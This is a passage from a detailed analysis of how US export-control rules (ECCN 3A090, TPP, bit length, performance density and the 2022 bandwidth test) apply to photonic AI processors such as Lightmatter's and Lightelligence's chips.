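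Eight bits therefore require an SNR of 49.9 decibels, or a signal with about 98,000 times the power of the noise. An optical engine with an SNR of 40 decibels has an ENOB of about 6.4. An 8-bit ADC would still return eight binary digits from it, but the last one or two would be mostly noise. *LightMat-HP* reports the same effect in commercial photonic components, where multiplication was highly accurate for short numbers but became more sensitive to noise and analog imperfections as the numbers grew longer. The paper's ENOB also accounts for distortion, such as the uneven response of the modulators.

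A laser's photons reach the detector at irregular times, which causes shot noise. If the detector receives an average of 10,000 photons per sample, the count typically varies by the square root of that number, 100, or 1%. With 40,000 photons, it varies by 200, or 0.5%. Quadrupling the light halves the relative error, which adds one bit. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes 256 times the optical power at the same sampling rate.

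The cost is different when another kind of noise dominates.

| Dominant noise | Effect of doubling the optical power | Light needed for one more bit |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic noise in the amplifier | Noise stays the same | 2 times as much |
| Shot noise | Noise rises by a factor of 1.4 | 4 times as much |
| Fluctuations in laser brightness | Noise doubles | More light does not help |

This is why Lightmatter described the energy cost of photonic computing as rising exponentially with precision, and faster than that in some cases.

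More light also doesn't correct drift or crosstalk. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.004 apart. If a weight of 0.500 drifts to 0.504 as the chip warms, it is off by a full step, and repeating the measurement gives the same error. Crosstalk is light leaking from one channel into another, and a 1% leak from a neighbouring channel at full brightness shifts a reading by about two and a half steps. Calibration and temperature control can reduce both errors, so an optical array's precision depends partly on its electronics and on how recently it was calibrated.

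### Five candidates for the legal bit length

BIS would probably not accept that an optical processor has no TPP, because its beams of light represent numbers that entered the machine as bits. An exporter could still argue that the inputs to an optical multiplication are the beams themselves, which have no bit length, and that the formula therefore produces no TPP. This argument follows the wording closely, and the deletion of the analog factor gives it some support. If the formula does apply, the bit length could come from any of five places.

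The resolution of the input DACs fits the wording fairly well, because the DACs receive each input in its last digital form before the multiplication. Anyone can check the resolution against the design, and it does not change with temperature. However, a DAC may have more bits than the data. Modulators respond unevenly to voltage, so a designer might use a table to map each of 256 input values to one of a 10-bit DAC's 1,024 settings. The machine would still multiply 8-bit numbers, but counting the DAC's bits would raise its TPP by 25%.

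The resolution of the weight settings matters because the definition takes the largest bit length among the inputs, and a weight is an input to the multiplication. In PACE's published task, for example, the input vector contained only ones and zeros, so the weights would determine the bit length. Spare bits are an even bigger problem for weights, because weights usually change slowly and a slow DAC can have a high resolution at little cost. A designer might use 16-bit DACs to correct for drift in an array that holds 8-bit weights.

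Weights can also be more accurate than their resolution suggests. *Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (2026) describes simulations of a library of 64 small optical devices, each shaped to multiply by one fixed matrix. The target matrices came from a grid of 3-bit settings. In a representative case, the simulated device reproduced its target with an error of 2.24%, which the paper converts to about 5.5 bits. Both figures are correct, because 3 bits describes the resolution of the settings and 5.5 bits describes how accurately the device reproduces its target. Using 5.5 bits instead of 3 would raise the TPP by 83%.

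The ENOB of the multiplication's result measures the precision the hardware actually achieves, so it gives the fairest comparison between an optical chip and a digital one. But it has serious problems as a legal test. The definition refers to the inputs of the multiplication, while the ENOB describes its result. The ENOB also varies between copies of a chip, and with temperature and laser power. A manufacturer could test its chip with a dim laser and declare 5 bits, and the customer could then get higher precision by turning up the power.

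Laboratories also calculate bit length differently. For the simulated devices, an error of 100% counts as zero bits, and each halving of the error adds one bit. This method converts the 2.24% error to 5.5 bits. If the 2.24% is a ratio of amplitudes, the converter formula gives 5.2 bits.

The resolution of the output ADC limits how much information leaves the optical engine. It would have counted under the 2022 definition for digital units, but it is the weakest candidate under the current text, which omits outputs. It is also a poor guide to the bit length of the inputs. A row of 64 products of unsigned 8-bit numbers can add up to about 4.2 million, which takes 22 bits to record exactly. An 8-bit ADC would discard the lower digits of that sum, but the inputs would still have 8 bits.

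Using the number format that software sees as the bit length has the advantage of matching how the rule treats digital chips. A 16-bit floating-point number normally has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent (which sets the scale) and ten for its digits. The digital circuit multiplies only the digits, plus one implied bit, and adds the exponents separately. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security counts such an operation at 16 bits in its own example, so the legal bit length already measures the length of a format rather than its precision.

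An optical processor's number format, though, may have little connection to its hardware. Software can accept 32-bit numbers, shorten them to 8 bits for the optics, and return 32-bit results. A graphics processor that did this would have a bit length of 8 for the multiplication, and the same should apply to an optical processor.

Probably the best reading of the 2023 text is that bit length means the number of bits in each value the electronics send to be multiplied in one pass, using the longer of the input and the weight. In a simple design this equals the resolution of the DACs, but it excludes bits used only to correct the hardware. The number stays the same over the chip's life, and the definition applies equally to optical and digital multipliers. Its main fault is that it fully counts bits that noise may have ruined. A manufacturer that sends 12-bit numbers into an engine with an ENOB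 of 6 gets twice the score that its accuracy justifies, although it can avoid this by sending shorter numbers.

### Combining several passes

An optical engine can produce a more precise result than its analog parts allow by splitting long numbers into short ones. Suppose that it can multiply only 4-bit numbers, from 0 to 15, and the task is 181 × 107. The electronics write 181 as 11 × 16 + 5, and 107 as 6 × 16 + 11. The optics then perform four multiplications:

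- 11 × 6 = 66
- 11 × 11 = 121
- 5 × 6 = 30
- 5 × 11 = 55

Digital logic shifts these results into place and adds them: 256 × 66 + 16 × (121 + 30) + 55 = 19,367, which is exactly 181 × 107. The same method works for whole matrices, with one pass for each pair of slices.

This depends on reading each pass accurately. An error of 1 in the first product becomes an error of 256 in the answer. If each pass adds 64 products of 4-bit numbers, the sum can reach 14,400, and reading it exactly takes a 14-bit ADC. Designers can add fewer products at a time, which is slower, or accept some rounding, which reduces precision.

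Slicing lowers the operation rate faster than it raises the bit length. The results below are for an array that performs 300 trillion 4-bit MACs per second.

| Bit length of both numbers | Passes | MacTOPS | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 8 | 4 | 75 | 1,200 |
| 16 | 16 | 18.75 | 600 |

If the chip offers all three modes, its score is the highest of the three TPP values, 2,400. An exporter may not multiply the 4-bit rate by 16, and a regulator should not do so either. The result would be 9,600, which the chip can never reach.

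TPP is harder to determine for designs that slice only the inputs. Suppose an array holds 8-bit weights but receives its inputs one bit at a time, at 300 trillion MACs per second. A complete 8-bit multiplication takes eight passes, so the array completes 37.5 trillion per second, which gives a TPP of 600. But each pass is also a multiplication, of a 1-bit input by an 8-bit weight. The bit length is defined as the larger of the two, so counting each pass gives a bit length of 8 and a TPP of 4,800.

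The lower figure makes more sense if users can only request complete 8-bit multiplications. If they can also run the array with 1-bit inputs, as PACE does in its Ising task, the text supports 4,800. That figure would overstate the chip's usefulness, since multiplying by a 1-bit input is far less computation than multiplying by an 8-bit one.

Repeating the same pass and averaging the readings also increases precision. Random noise falls with the square root of the number of passes, so each additional bit takes four times as many passes. A machine that goes from 8 bits to 9 this way keeps only 28% of its TPP. Averaging does not reduce drift or crosstalk, because those errors are nearly the same in every pass.

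### Lightmatter's 2025 processor

Lightmatter's photonic processor, described in *Nature* in 2025, shows how much a number format can differ from the analog hardware. The package contains six chips. Four are photonic tensor cores, each with a 128 × 128 array on a die measuring 14 by 24.96 millimetres, according to Physics World. Two digital control dies are stacked vertically with the cores. The package has about a million photonic components and 50 billion transistors.

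The cores carry their inputs as light but multiply them by weights and sum the results in analog electronics, so the question of bit length applies to electrical currents as well as to light.

Lightmatter reported that its photonic processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second in 16-bit adaptive block floating point (ABFP), using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Dedicated circuits control and stabilise each photonic component, because its behaviour changes with temperature. One server holds up to eight of the photonic processors and two ordinary Intel processors, and developers program the system through standard AI software such as PyTorch.

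Analog hardware has a fixed range and loses small values in its noise. ABFP addresses this by giving each block of numbers one scale factor, based on the largest absolute value in the block, whereas ordinary floating point gives every number its own exponent. The electronics divide the block by that factor, round the results to short fixed-point numbers, and send them to the analog hardware to be multiplied. The electronics then multiply the output by the scale factors of the inputs and the weights.

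For example, a block might contain 0.02, −0.5, 3.2 and 1.6, and the hardware might accept whole numbers from −127 to 127. Scaling the largest value, 3.2, to 127 and rounding turns the block into 1, −20, 127 and 64. A second block whose values are all ten times smaller becomes the same four whole numbers if it has its own scale factor of 0.32, so it loses no more precision than the first block. With the first block's scale factor, it would become 0, −2, 13 and 6, and its smallest value would be lost.

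Lightmatter combined this format with an amplifier in front of each ADC. If inputs and weights lie between −1 and 1, a sum of 128 products could be anywhere from −128 to 128, and a 10-bit ADC covering that range would have steps of 0.25. In practice, positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the values are random and evenly spread, the sum usually lies between about −8 and 8. The amplifier can therefore increase the signal by a factor of eight, and the electronics divide the result by eight after conversion. This reduces the step to about 0.03, which is equivalent to three more bits, but any sum beyond ±16 then exceeds the ADC's range.

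The processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (a language model from 2018) and an algorithm that learned to play Atari games. According to Lightmatter, accuracy approached that of 32-bit digital systems without retraining for the hardware, though it depended heavily on the amplification and on how many products each sum contained. These results are good evidence that analog arithmetic, scaling and amplification work together for models of this kind, but not that any single multiplication was accurate to 16 bits, because neural networks tolerate considerable error.

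The TPP also depends on what Lightmatter counted as an operation. Four arrays of 128 × 128 hold 65,536 weights, so 65.5 trillion operations per second is one billion per second for each weight. If each MAC counts as two operations, as on most data sheets, the arrays take a new vector every 2 nanoseconds. If each MAC counts as one, they take a new vector every nanosecond and the TPP doubles. The table gives both results. Lightmatter's article does not specify the resolution of the converters, so the table gives results for several resolutions and several values of the ENOB.

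| Source of the bit length | Bits | TPP, two operations per MAC | TPP, one operation per MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENOB of the product, if 7 | 7 | 459 | 917 |
| Input DAC, weight setting or output ADC, if 8 | 8 | 524 | 1,048 |
| The same, if 10 | 10 | 655 | 1,310 |
| The same, if 12 | 12 | 786 | 1,572 |
| ABFP format | 16 | 1,048 | 2,096 |
| 32-bit format of the original model | 32 | 2,096 | 4,192 |

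The old factor of 8 would give the same TPP as 8-bit converters. On the usual data-sheet count, every candidate bit length except that of the 32-bit format keeps the processor's TPP below 1,600, the lowest that matters under 3A090. The 32-bit format is easy to reject because the hardware shortens the numbers before multiplying them. If Lightmatter counted each MAC as one operation, the ABFP label would also push the TPP above 1,600, and the classification would depend on performance density.

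The choice of bit length would matter more for a larger version. Physics World reported that the team believes the architecture could scale to a 512 × 512 array on a single die. Under the two-operation count, four such arrays at the same speed would perform 1,049 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,194 at 4 bits, 8,389 at 8 bits and 16,777 at 16 bits. A 4-bit version would fall below the main threshold of 4,800, and a 5-bit version would exceed it.

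### Precision measured in recent chips

Most figures reported for recent photonic chips are between 7 and 10 bits, but they measure different things. The most detailed come from *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026), which describes a 16 × 16 array on lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties respond quickly to voltage. Its measurements include errors from the electronics that generate and read the signals as well as from the optics.

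| Measurement on the lithium niobate core | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signed multiplication, over the full output range | 8.2 |
| Average over 256 physical channels | 8.3 |
| Best set of 1,000 measurements | 9.2 |
| Sums of products, with the core reused to compute a 256 × 256 matrix | 9.9 |

The channels were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.14 bits. In a separate test of 60 consecutive computation cycles, the precision of the sums averaged 9.84 bits and was 9.64 in the last cycle, compared with 8.58 for individual multiplications. Sums are probably more precise because random errors partly cancel when many products are added, so the error grows more slowly than the range of possible results. The higher precision does not mean that the inputs had more bits.

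For a fixed MAC rate, this core's TPP would be 20% higher with the largest of these figures than with the smallest. An exporter who had to use ENOB would need to know which measurement BIS meant, how long the test should last, and whether to report the figure for the average chip or the best one.

Opticore, the startup whose processor multiplies at the detector, has reported somewhat lower precision at a much higher speed. Hamerly's *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* describes a 256 × 256 processor that computes with up to 7 bits at 20 billion samples per second. In the demonstration, all the components worked across the 256 × 100 detector channels. A separate lithium niobate chip with 64 modulators supplied the signals, so the experiment did not run the whole array at once.

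If all 65,536 detectors did run at that speed, they would perform about 1,311 trillion MACs per second. The TPP would be about 18,350 at 7 bits, 20,970 at 8 bits and 26,200 at 10 bits. All three are far above the 3A090.a threshold, but the bit length could still affect a licence application. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security limited case-by-case review for China and Macau to products with a TPP below 21,000, among other conditions. If 3A090 covered the complete system, it would meet that limit with 7-bit or 8-bit inputs but not with 10-bit inputs.

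PACE's average accuracy of 7.61 bits is in the same range. The similarity suggests that designers are aiming for the 8-bit numbers that many AI models use, and that much higher accuracy would take too much power. A few more years of work on calibration might raise the figures, but there may be little demand for the extra accuracy. As Lightmatter pointed out, AI computing has moved from 32-bit numbers to formats as short as 4 bits, which suits analog hardware.

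### What a fixed factor gains and loses

Restoring a fixed factor of 8 would remove most of this uncertainty. An exporter could calculate the score from the MAC rate alone, without deciding which converter mattered or paying for a test of precision. A manufacturer could not lower its score by dimming a laser or choosing a convenient definition of ENOB. BIS could also check the result without access to the chip.

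Using a factor of 8 would lose little accuracy for most of the chips measured so far. It overstates a precision of 7 bits by 14% and understates one of 9.9 bits by 19%. These errors are small compared with the gap between a chip's advertised peak speed and its average speed, and tiny compared with the uncertainty about how to count a lens's operations.

The factor of 8 works less well for 4-bit designs. A 4-bit optical engine would reach a score of 4,800 at 600 TOPS, while a digital chip with 4-bit inputs would reach it at 1,200 TOPS. If the factor applied to every pass, an optical array that combined four 4-bit passes into each 8-bit multiplication would have four times the score of a digital chip that completed the same number of 8-bit multiplications per second. For a 12-bit analog engine, however, the factor would leave out a third of the bits.

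Neither distortion would change how the rules treat the largest machines. Using a bit length of 8 instead of 4 would raise the TPP of the chip that Neurophos projects from 1.88 million to 3.76 million, but both figures are far above the main threshold. The choice would matter most for a 4-bit optical accelerator that performs between 600 and 1,200 TOPS, because a bit length of 8 would move it from below the threshold to above it.

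## Performance density when the photonic die uses old manufacturing

For a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, classification under 3A090 depends on performance density. The die area used to calculate it includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors. Photonic dies rarely have such transistors, so the part of an optical processor that does the multiplying usually doesn't count toward the area.

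### Why the rule divides by area

BIS added the density test in October 2023 after learning that some chips outside the 2022 controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Cutting a large chip into several small ones lowers the TPP of each piece but does not change the density. A chip with a TPP of 6,400 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 8. Each quarter of it would have a TPP of 1,600, an area of 200 square millimetres and a density of 8, so 3A090.a would still cover it. If the chip were cut into five, each piece would have a TPP of only 1,280 and 3A090.a would not cover it, but the buyer would have to link more chips to get the same performance.

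BIS probably left older dies out of the area to stop designers from lowering a chip's performance density with blank silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 200 square millimetres of advanced silicon has a density of 10. If all silicon counted, adding 500 square millimetres of cheap, blank silicon to the package would lower the density to 2.9, which is too low for either paragraph to cover the chip at that TPP.

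The January 2025 text of 3A090 repeats the 2023 definition, and the November 2026 rule very probably left it alone.

### Planar and non-planar transistors

A transistor in a logic chip is a switch. The voltage on its gate determines whether current flows through a narrow channel of silicon. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat in the chip's surface, with the gate on top. As engineers made channels shorter, the gate lost control of the current deeper in the silicon, and the switch leaked when it was supposed to be off.

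Non-planar transistors solve this by raising the channel above the surface. In the most common type, the FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In newer designs, the gate surrounds the channel. Intel introduced fins in its 22-nanometre process, and most other manufacturers followed at 16 or 14 nanometres. Typical 28-nanometre chips use planar transistors, while nearly all current AI processors use non-planar ones.

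Photonic dies gain little from these advances. The infrared light they use has a wavelength of roughly 400 nanometres inside silicon, and a waveguide much narrower than that confines the light poorly. Modulators and microrings are larger still. Finer manufacturing can make the edges of a waveguide smoother but cannot shrink the device much, so manufacturers generally use cheaper equipment from the 45-nanometre generation or earlier. Many photonic dies contain no transistors, while others have planar transistors next to the waveguides.

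### One optical engine, several densities

Suppose an optical engine has a TPP of 2,000. A 112 × 112 array reaches this at 8 bits when it processes 10 billion new vectors per second. The engine's photonic die covers 600 square millimetres and its digital control die covers 100. Suppose also that both dies form a single integrated circuit, and that optical operations count toward TPP because the control die is a digital processing unit.

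If the control die has non-planar transistors, the applicable die area is 100 square millimetres and the density is 20. That is more than three times the 5.92 threshold, so the package falls under 3A090.a. If the rule counted all 700 square millimetres, the density would be about 2.9 and neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b would apply, because they cover a chip with a TPP of 2,000 only if its density is at least 3.2.

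The size of the control die matters too. The results below assume that a larger control die performs no multiplications of its own.

| Control die | Applicable die area | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-planar, 100 mm² | 100 mm² | 20 | 3A090.a |
| Non-planar, 400 mm² | 400 mm² | 5.0 | 3A090.b |
| Non-planar, 700 mm² | 700 mm² | 2.9 | Neither paragraph |
| Planar, any size | 0 | Undefined | Probably neither paragraph |

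Performance density normally measures how much computing an electronic chip delivers per square millimetre of advanced silicon. For this engine, it divides the photonic die's performance by the area of a separate die made of advanced silicon. Among the packages with a defined density, the one with the smallest area of advanced silicon therefore has the highest density, even though the optics are identical in every row.

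Lightmatter's 2025 processor is an actual example if its TPP is 2,096, the higher of the two counts at 16 bits. Its four photonic dies cover about 1,400 square millimetres, but they would count toward the area used to calculate performance density only if they were logic dies with non-planar transistors. If they do not count, the package falls under 3A090.a if the two control dies total up to 354 square millimetres, and under 3A090.b if they total between 354 and 655.

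The control dies are almost certainly non-planar, because the package has 50 billion transistors. Nvidia's GM200, one of the largest planar 28-nanometre graphics chips, had 8 billion on about 600 square millimetres. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, has 54 billion on 826. At the A100's average spacing, Lightmatter's transistors would take up about 760 square millimetres and the performance density would be about 2.8, so the processor would fall outside both paragraphs. This is a rough estimate, and a newer process would fit the transistors into less area and raise the performance density.

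### An area of zero

If the control die is planar, the example's applicable die area is zero, so its performance density (2,000 divided by zero) is undefined. The technical notes to 3A090 contain no rule for this case.

An exporter would argue that the entry requires a density of "5.92 or more", and that a product with no density cannot meet that. A regulator could reply that density rises without limit as the area shrinks. The engine would have a density of 200 with 10 square millimetres of non-planar logic and 2,000 with 1 square millimetre, so it seems odd for the control to stop applying when the area reaches zero.

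The exporter has the better argument. BIS chose to count only advanced silicon, so the test doesn't measure a product that has none. Treating the density as infinite would also put every planar chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more under 3A090.a, the stricter paragraph, however large and inefficient the chip was.

The gap has probably mattered little for electronic chips. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28-nanometre chip from 2015, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 736. A planar digital chip would need more than twice that throughput to reach 1,600. Optical engines could reach that TPP more easily because their throughput does not depend on small transistors.

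On the exporter's reading, an optical package made entirely on planar processes could have a TPP just under 4,800 and stay outside both paragraphs. Adding a non-planar logic die of a few square millimetres, even one that only handled communications, would put the package under 3A090.a. This problem doesn't arise at a TPP of 4,800, where density no longer matters.

### Chips for uses outside data centres

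Note 2 to 3A090.a and 3A090.b excludes chips that are not meant for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. An optical processor that helps a vehicle interpret its sensors could therefore have a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 20 without falling under 3A090.

Most of the optical accelerators now approaching the market would not qualify for the exclusion. Lumai sells servers for running language models, and Lightelligence's PACE 2 is a card that plugs into a standard server. Advertising such a card for factories or hospitals would not be enough, since its design would still suggest data-centre use. A chip for vehicles could also lose the exclusion if its maker promoted it to cloud companies.

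The exclusion depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, not on how a particular buyer uses it. Under Note 4, a chip that Note 2 excludes also cannot bring a computer under 4A090 or an item under one of the .z paragraphs, so an excluded optical package could not come back under control through 3A001.z.

A chip for other uses with a TPP of 4,800 or more is still controlled under 3A090.a, but its exporter may be able to use the licence exceptions Notified Advanced Computing or Advanced Computing Authorized. The Bureau of Industry and Security created Notified Advanced Computing in the 2023 rule.

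### What a foundry must presume

A foundry, which makes chips that other companies design, often cannot tell how powerful those chips will be. Performance is hard to judge from a design file, and contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The customer may also send the finished die to another company, which packages it into a more powerful product. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that some customers were exploiting these limits by misstating their chips' performance.

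Its January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that manufacturers can check. When a foundry or a packaging company exports an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres. The term covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or below, as well as logic chips with non-planar transistors on any process. The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, and they could originally overcome it in three ways:

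- An approved or authorised designer attests that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a BIS list of approved firms attests to the same transistor count.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The original list of 24 packaging companies included Fabrinet, a specialist in optical components.

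A typical photonic die does not trigger the presumption, because it is not a logic chip and its process is too old. The control die may, depending on how the foundry makes it.

| Die | Adds to applicable die area | Triggers the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic die without transistors | No | No |
| Control die, 28 nm, planar | No | No |
| Control die, 22 nm, non-planar | Yes | Yes |
| Control die, 12 nm, non-planar | Yes | Yes |
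| Control die, 16/14 nm or below, planar | No | Yes |

The last row describes an unusual product, but it shows that the density test depends only on the shape of the transistors, while the presumption also depends on the process generation.

Transistor count is a poor test for optical processors. A foundry may estimate the count by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimetre. For a typical 7-nanometre process that number is about 90 million, so the 100-square-millimetre control die in the example would have about 9 billion. This count leaves out the photonic die. The package would easily pass the transistor test, even though its performance density of 20 means it is controlled under 3A090.a.

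A low transistor count is good evidence that an electronic chip has modest performance, because every multiplier needs transistors. An optical engine can multiply with almost none, so it could pass the transistor test despite high performance. Passing removes only the presumption, however, and a foundry that knew the package exceeded the 3A090.a limits would presumably still need a licence. Lightmatter's processor, by contrast, would fail the test if most of its 50 billion transistors are in its control dies, even if its real TPP were only 1,048.

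### The November 2026 change

The new rule keeps the presumption but gives some designers fewer ways to overcome it. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, explained that designers can no longer rely on the transistor count if they or their ultimate parent are based in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They can now overcome the presumption only with an attestation from an approved or authorised designer. The change is meant to stop Chinese-backed companies from setting up shell firms in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the count.

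Under the January 2025 rule, a company based in China cannot become an approved or authorised designer. BIS does not accept companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country onto the approved list, and the definition of an authorised designer excludes them too. If a Chinese company designs a 12-nanometre control die for an optical engine, the foundry now needs a licence or an applicable exception, even if the die performs no multiplications. A Singaporean company could still apply for approval.

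Designers in most allied countries can still use the transistor count. Companies headquartered in Taiwan or in group A:1 or A:5, which include Germany and the United Kingdom, can also qualify as authorised designers if they agree to certain reporting and have no ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. From 31 December 2026 they must also have applied for approval, and their authorised status lasts for 180 days after they apply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). The deadline was originally in April. The first list of 33 approved designers included Nvidia, Intel and Cerebras but no company that specialises in optical computing.

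The Taiwanese foundry TSMC appears to have gone further than the presumption requires. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers can generally still order 28-nanometre and 40-nanometre chips, but only if the chips have no high-bandwidth memory and do not need advanced packaging.

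The packaging condition could affect optical processors that the presumption does not cover. PACE's 28-nanometre control chip does not trigger the presumption, but it is bonded face to face with the photonic die. If TSMC regards such bonding as advanced packaging, a Chinese company could have trouble ordering a similar control chip there, even though the chip's package has no applicable die area under the density test.

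## The interconnect-bandwidth test of 2022 and its removal in 2023

For its first year, ECCN 3A090 covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. BIS dropped the data-exchange condition in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed two products that fell just short of it. A photonic processor with slow data links would have escaped the original entry however fast it computed, but slow links no longer exempt it. BIS has since used bandwidth elsewhere in the chip controls, mainly to measure traffic between a processor and its memory.

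### The 600 GB/s condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 entry covered integrated circuits with both an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and a processing score of 4,800 or more. A chip with a score of 20,000 and a rate of 500 GB/s was outside the entry, as was one with a score of 4,000 and a rate of 5,000 GB/s.

The rate included traffic in both directions over all inputs and outputs, so a chip that sent 300 GB/s while receiving another 300 GB/s reached the limit. Traffic with volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, did not count. This excluded traffic between an AI processor and the high-bandwidth memory beside it, which can reach several thousand GB/s. Traffic with flash storage, which is not volatile, counted.

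Makers of optical links usually quote speeds in bits per second and for one direction only. An 800-gigabit transceiver sends 100 GB/s and receives another 100 GB/s, so each one added 200 GB/s to the total, and three were enough to reach 600 GB/s.

The entry also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate. Without those words, a maker could have sold a fast chip with a software limit that the buyer could remove. As with processing speed, BIS assumed that the rate was the highest one the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure.

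### Why link speed matters for training

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must constantly combine their results. One common method splits each weight matrix among several chips. Each chip then computes a partial sum for every entry of the result, and the chips must add these sums together before the next part of the model can start.

Suppose eight chips share about 400 million of a model's weights and process 8,192 tokens together. Each chip has the same peak arithmetic speed as Nvidia's H100 and H200. Each performs about 410 billion MACs, which takes 0.83 milliseconds at its peak rate for 16-bit numbers. If the result has 8,192 entries per token, each chip ends up with 134 megabytes of partial sums. In a standard method of combining these sums, each chip sends about 235 megabytes and receives the same amount. If the chips can exchange one set of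 results while computing the next, the slower activity determines how fast they can work.

| Link speed, both directions | Time to exchange results | Pace at peak computing speed | Pace at half of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s | 0.52 ms | 0.83 ms | 1.67 ms |
| 400 GB/s | 1.17 ms | 1.17 ms | 1.67 ms |

If the chips run at peak speed, the slower links make the job take 40% longer. At half of peak, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, the slower links add no time. If the chips had to stop computing during each exchange, the links would add about 30% even at half of peak. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on how well engineers arrange the work so that chips keep computing while they exchange data.

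### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's data-centre chips exchange data through direct connections called NVLink. The A100 had twelve of these at 50 GB/s each, or 600 GB/s in total. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which had eight connections and the same arithmetic speed as the A100. It similarly adapted the H100 into the H800, cutting the total link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use but AI models rarely do.

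The table below adds the chip's connection to its host computer, which also counted toward the aggregate rate. The scores use the current TPP formula.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate | 2022 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 1,028 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 528 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
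| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 5,285 | 64 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 GB/s | Outside | Outside |

The H800 had more than three times the TPP of the A100, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence while the A100 needed one.

Slower links caused some inconvenience. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reported that it avoided splitting matrices among chips during training because the H800's limited links made this inefficient. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processor blocks on each chip to manage communication. These measures required skill and used some computing capacity, but DeepSeek still produced one of the strongest models of its time, which is good evidence that a limit of 600 GB/s on each chip could not prevent large-scale training.

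### BIS's reasons, and a reply that contradicts the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule removed interconnect bandwidth as a parameter for identifying restricted chips. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), cites public comments, recent technological developments, and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security, but does not elaborate on any of them.

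The comments are the least convincing of the three grounds for removing the test. Of the comments on 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised, only one concerned the transfer rate, and it was a request for a clearer definition. The other two grounds fit the A800 and H800 well. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, said that BIS had replaced interconnect speed with performance density, and noted that Nvidia had designed both chips to comply with the 2022 rule.

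Administration officials told reporters that the new density threshold would capture the two chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. This explanation was misleading because both chips had a TPP above 4,800. Removing the transfer-rate test was enough to bring them under 3A090.a, whatever their density. The density test mattered for chips with a lower TPP.

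The removal also affected chips that Nvidia had not designed around the rule. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, listed the L40S and the RTX 4090 among the products affected, neither of which has NVLink. The 2022 transfer-rate test had in effect separated most gaming cards from data-centre processors. The 2023 rule distinguishes them by how a company designs and markets a chip, and only below a TPP of 4,800.

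The rule is inconsistent about the transfer rate. In reply to the comment on it, listed as Topic 21, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" and referred the commenter to the new technical notes for greater clarity. But neither the revised paragraphs nor the four new notes include a transfer rate.

The text of the entry should prevail, because it is the regulation and the reply is only part of the explanation printed before it. The press release is consistent with the entry, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also read the revised text as removing the parameter. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may have been written with 3A991.p in mind, where a similar test remains at 150 GB/s. An exporter who relied on the reply to ship an H800 to China would have had a weak defence.

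### Three optical products under both texts

For photonic processors, the 2023 revision widened the entry by dropping the link-speed condition and probably narrowed it by requiring a digital processing unit.

**A fast photonic multiplier with narrow input and output.** Large optical arrays need surprisingly little data for the arithmetic they do. An array with N inputs and N outputs that processes f vectors per second, with 8 bits per value, has the following traffic and TPP:

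```
Traffic = 2 × N × f / 10^9 GB/s
TPP     = 16 × N² × f / 10^12
```

At a TPP of 4,800, the traffic is 600,000/N GB/s, so an array with a side of N = 1,000 would reach both 2022 limits at once.

| Side of the array | New vectors per second | Traffic at a TPP of about 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | 10 billion | 3,480 GB/s |
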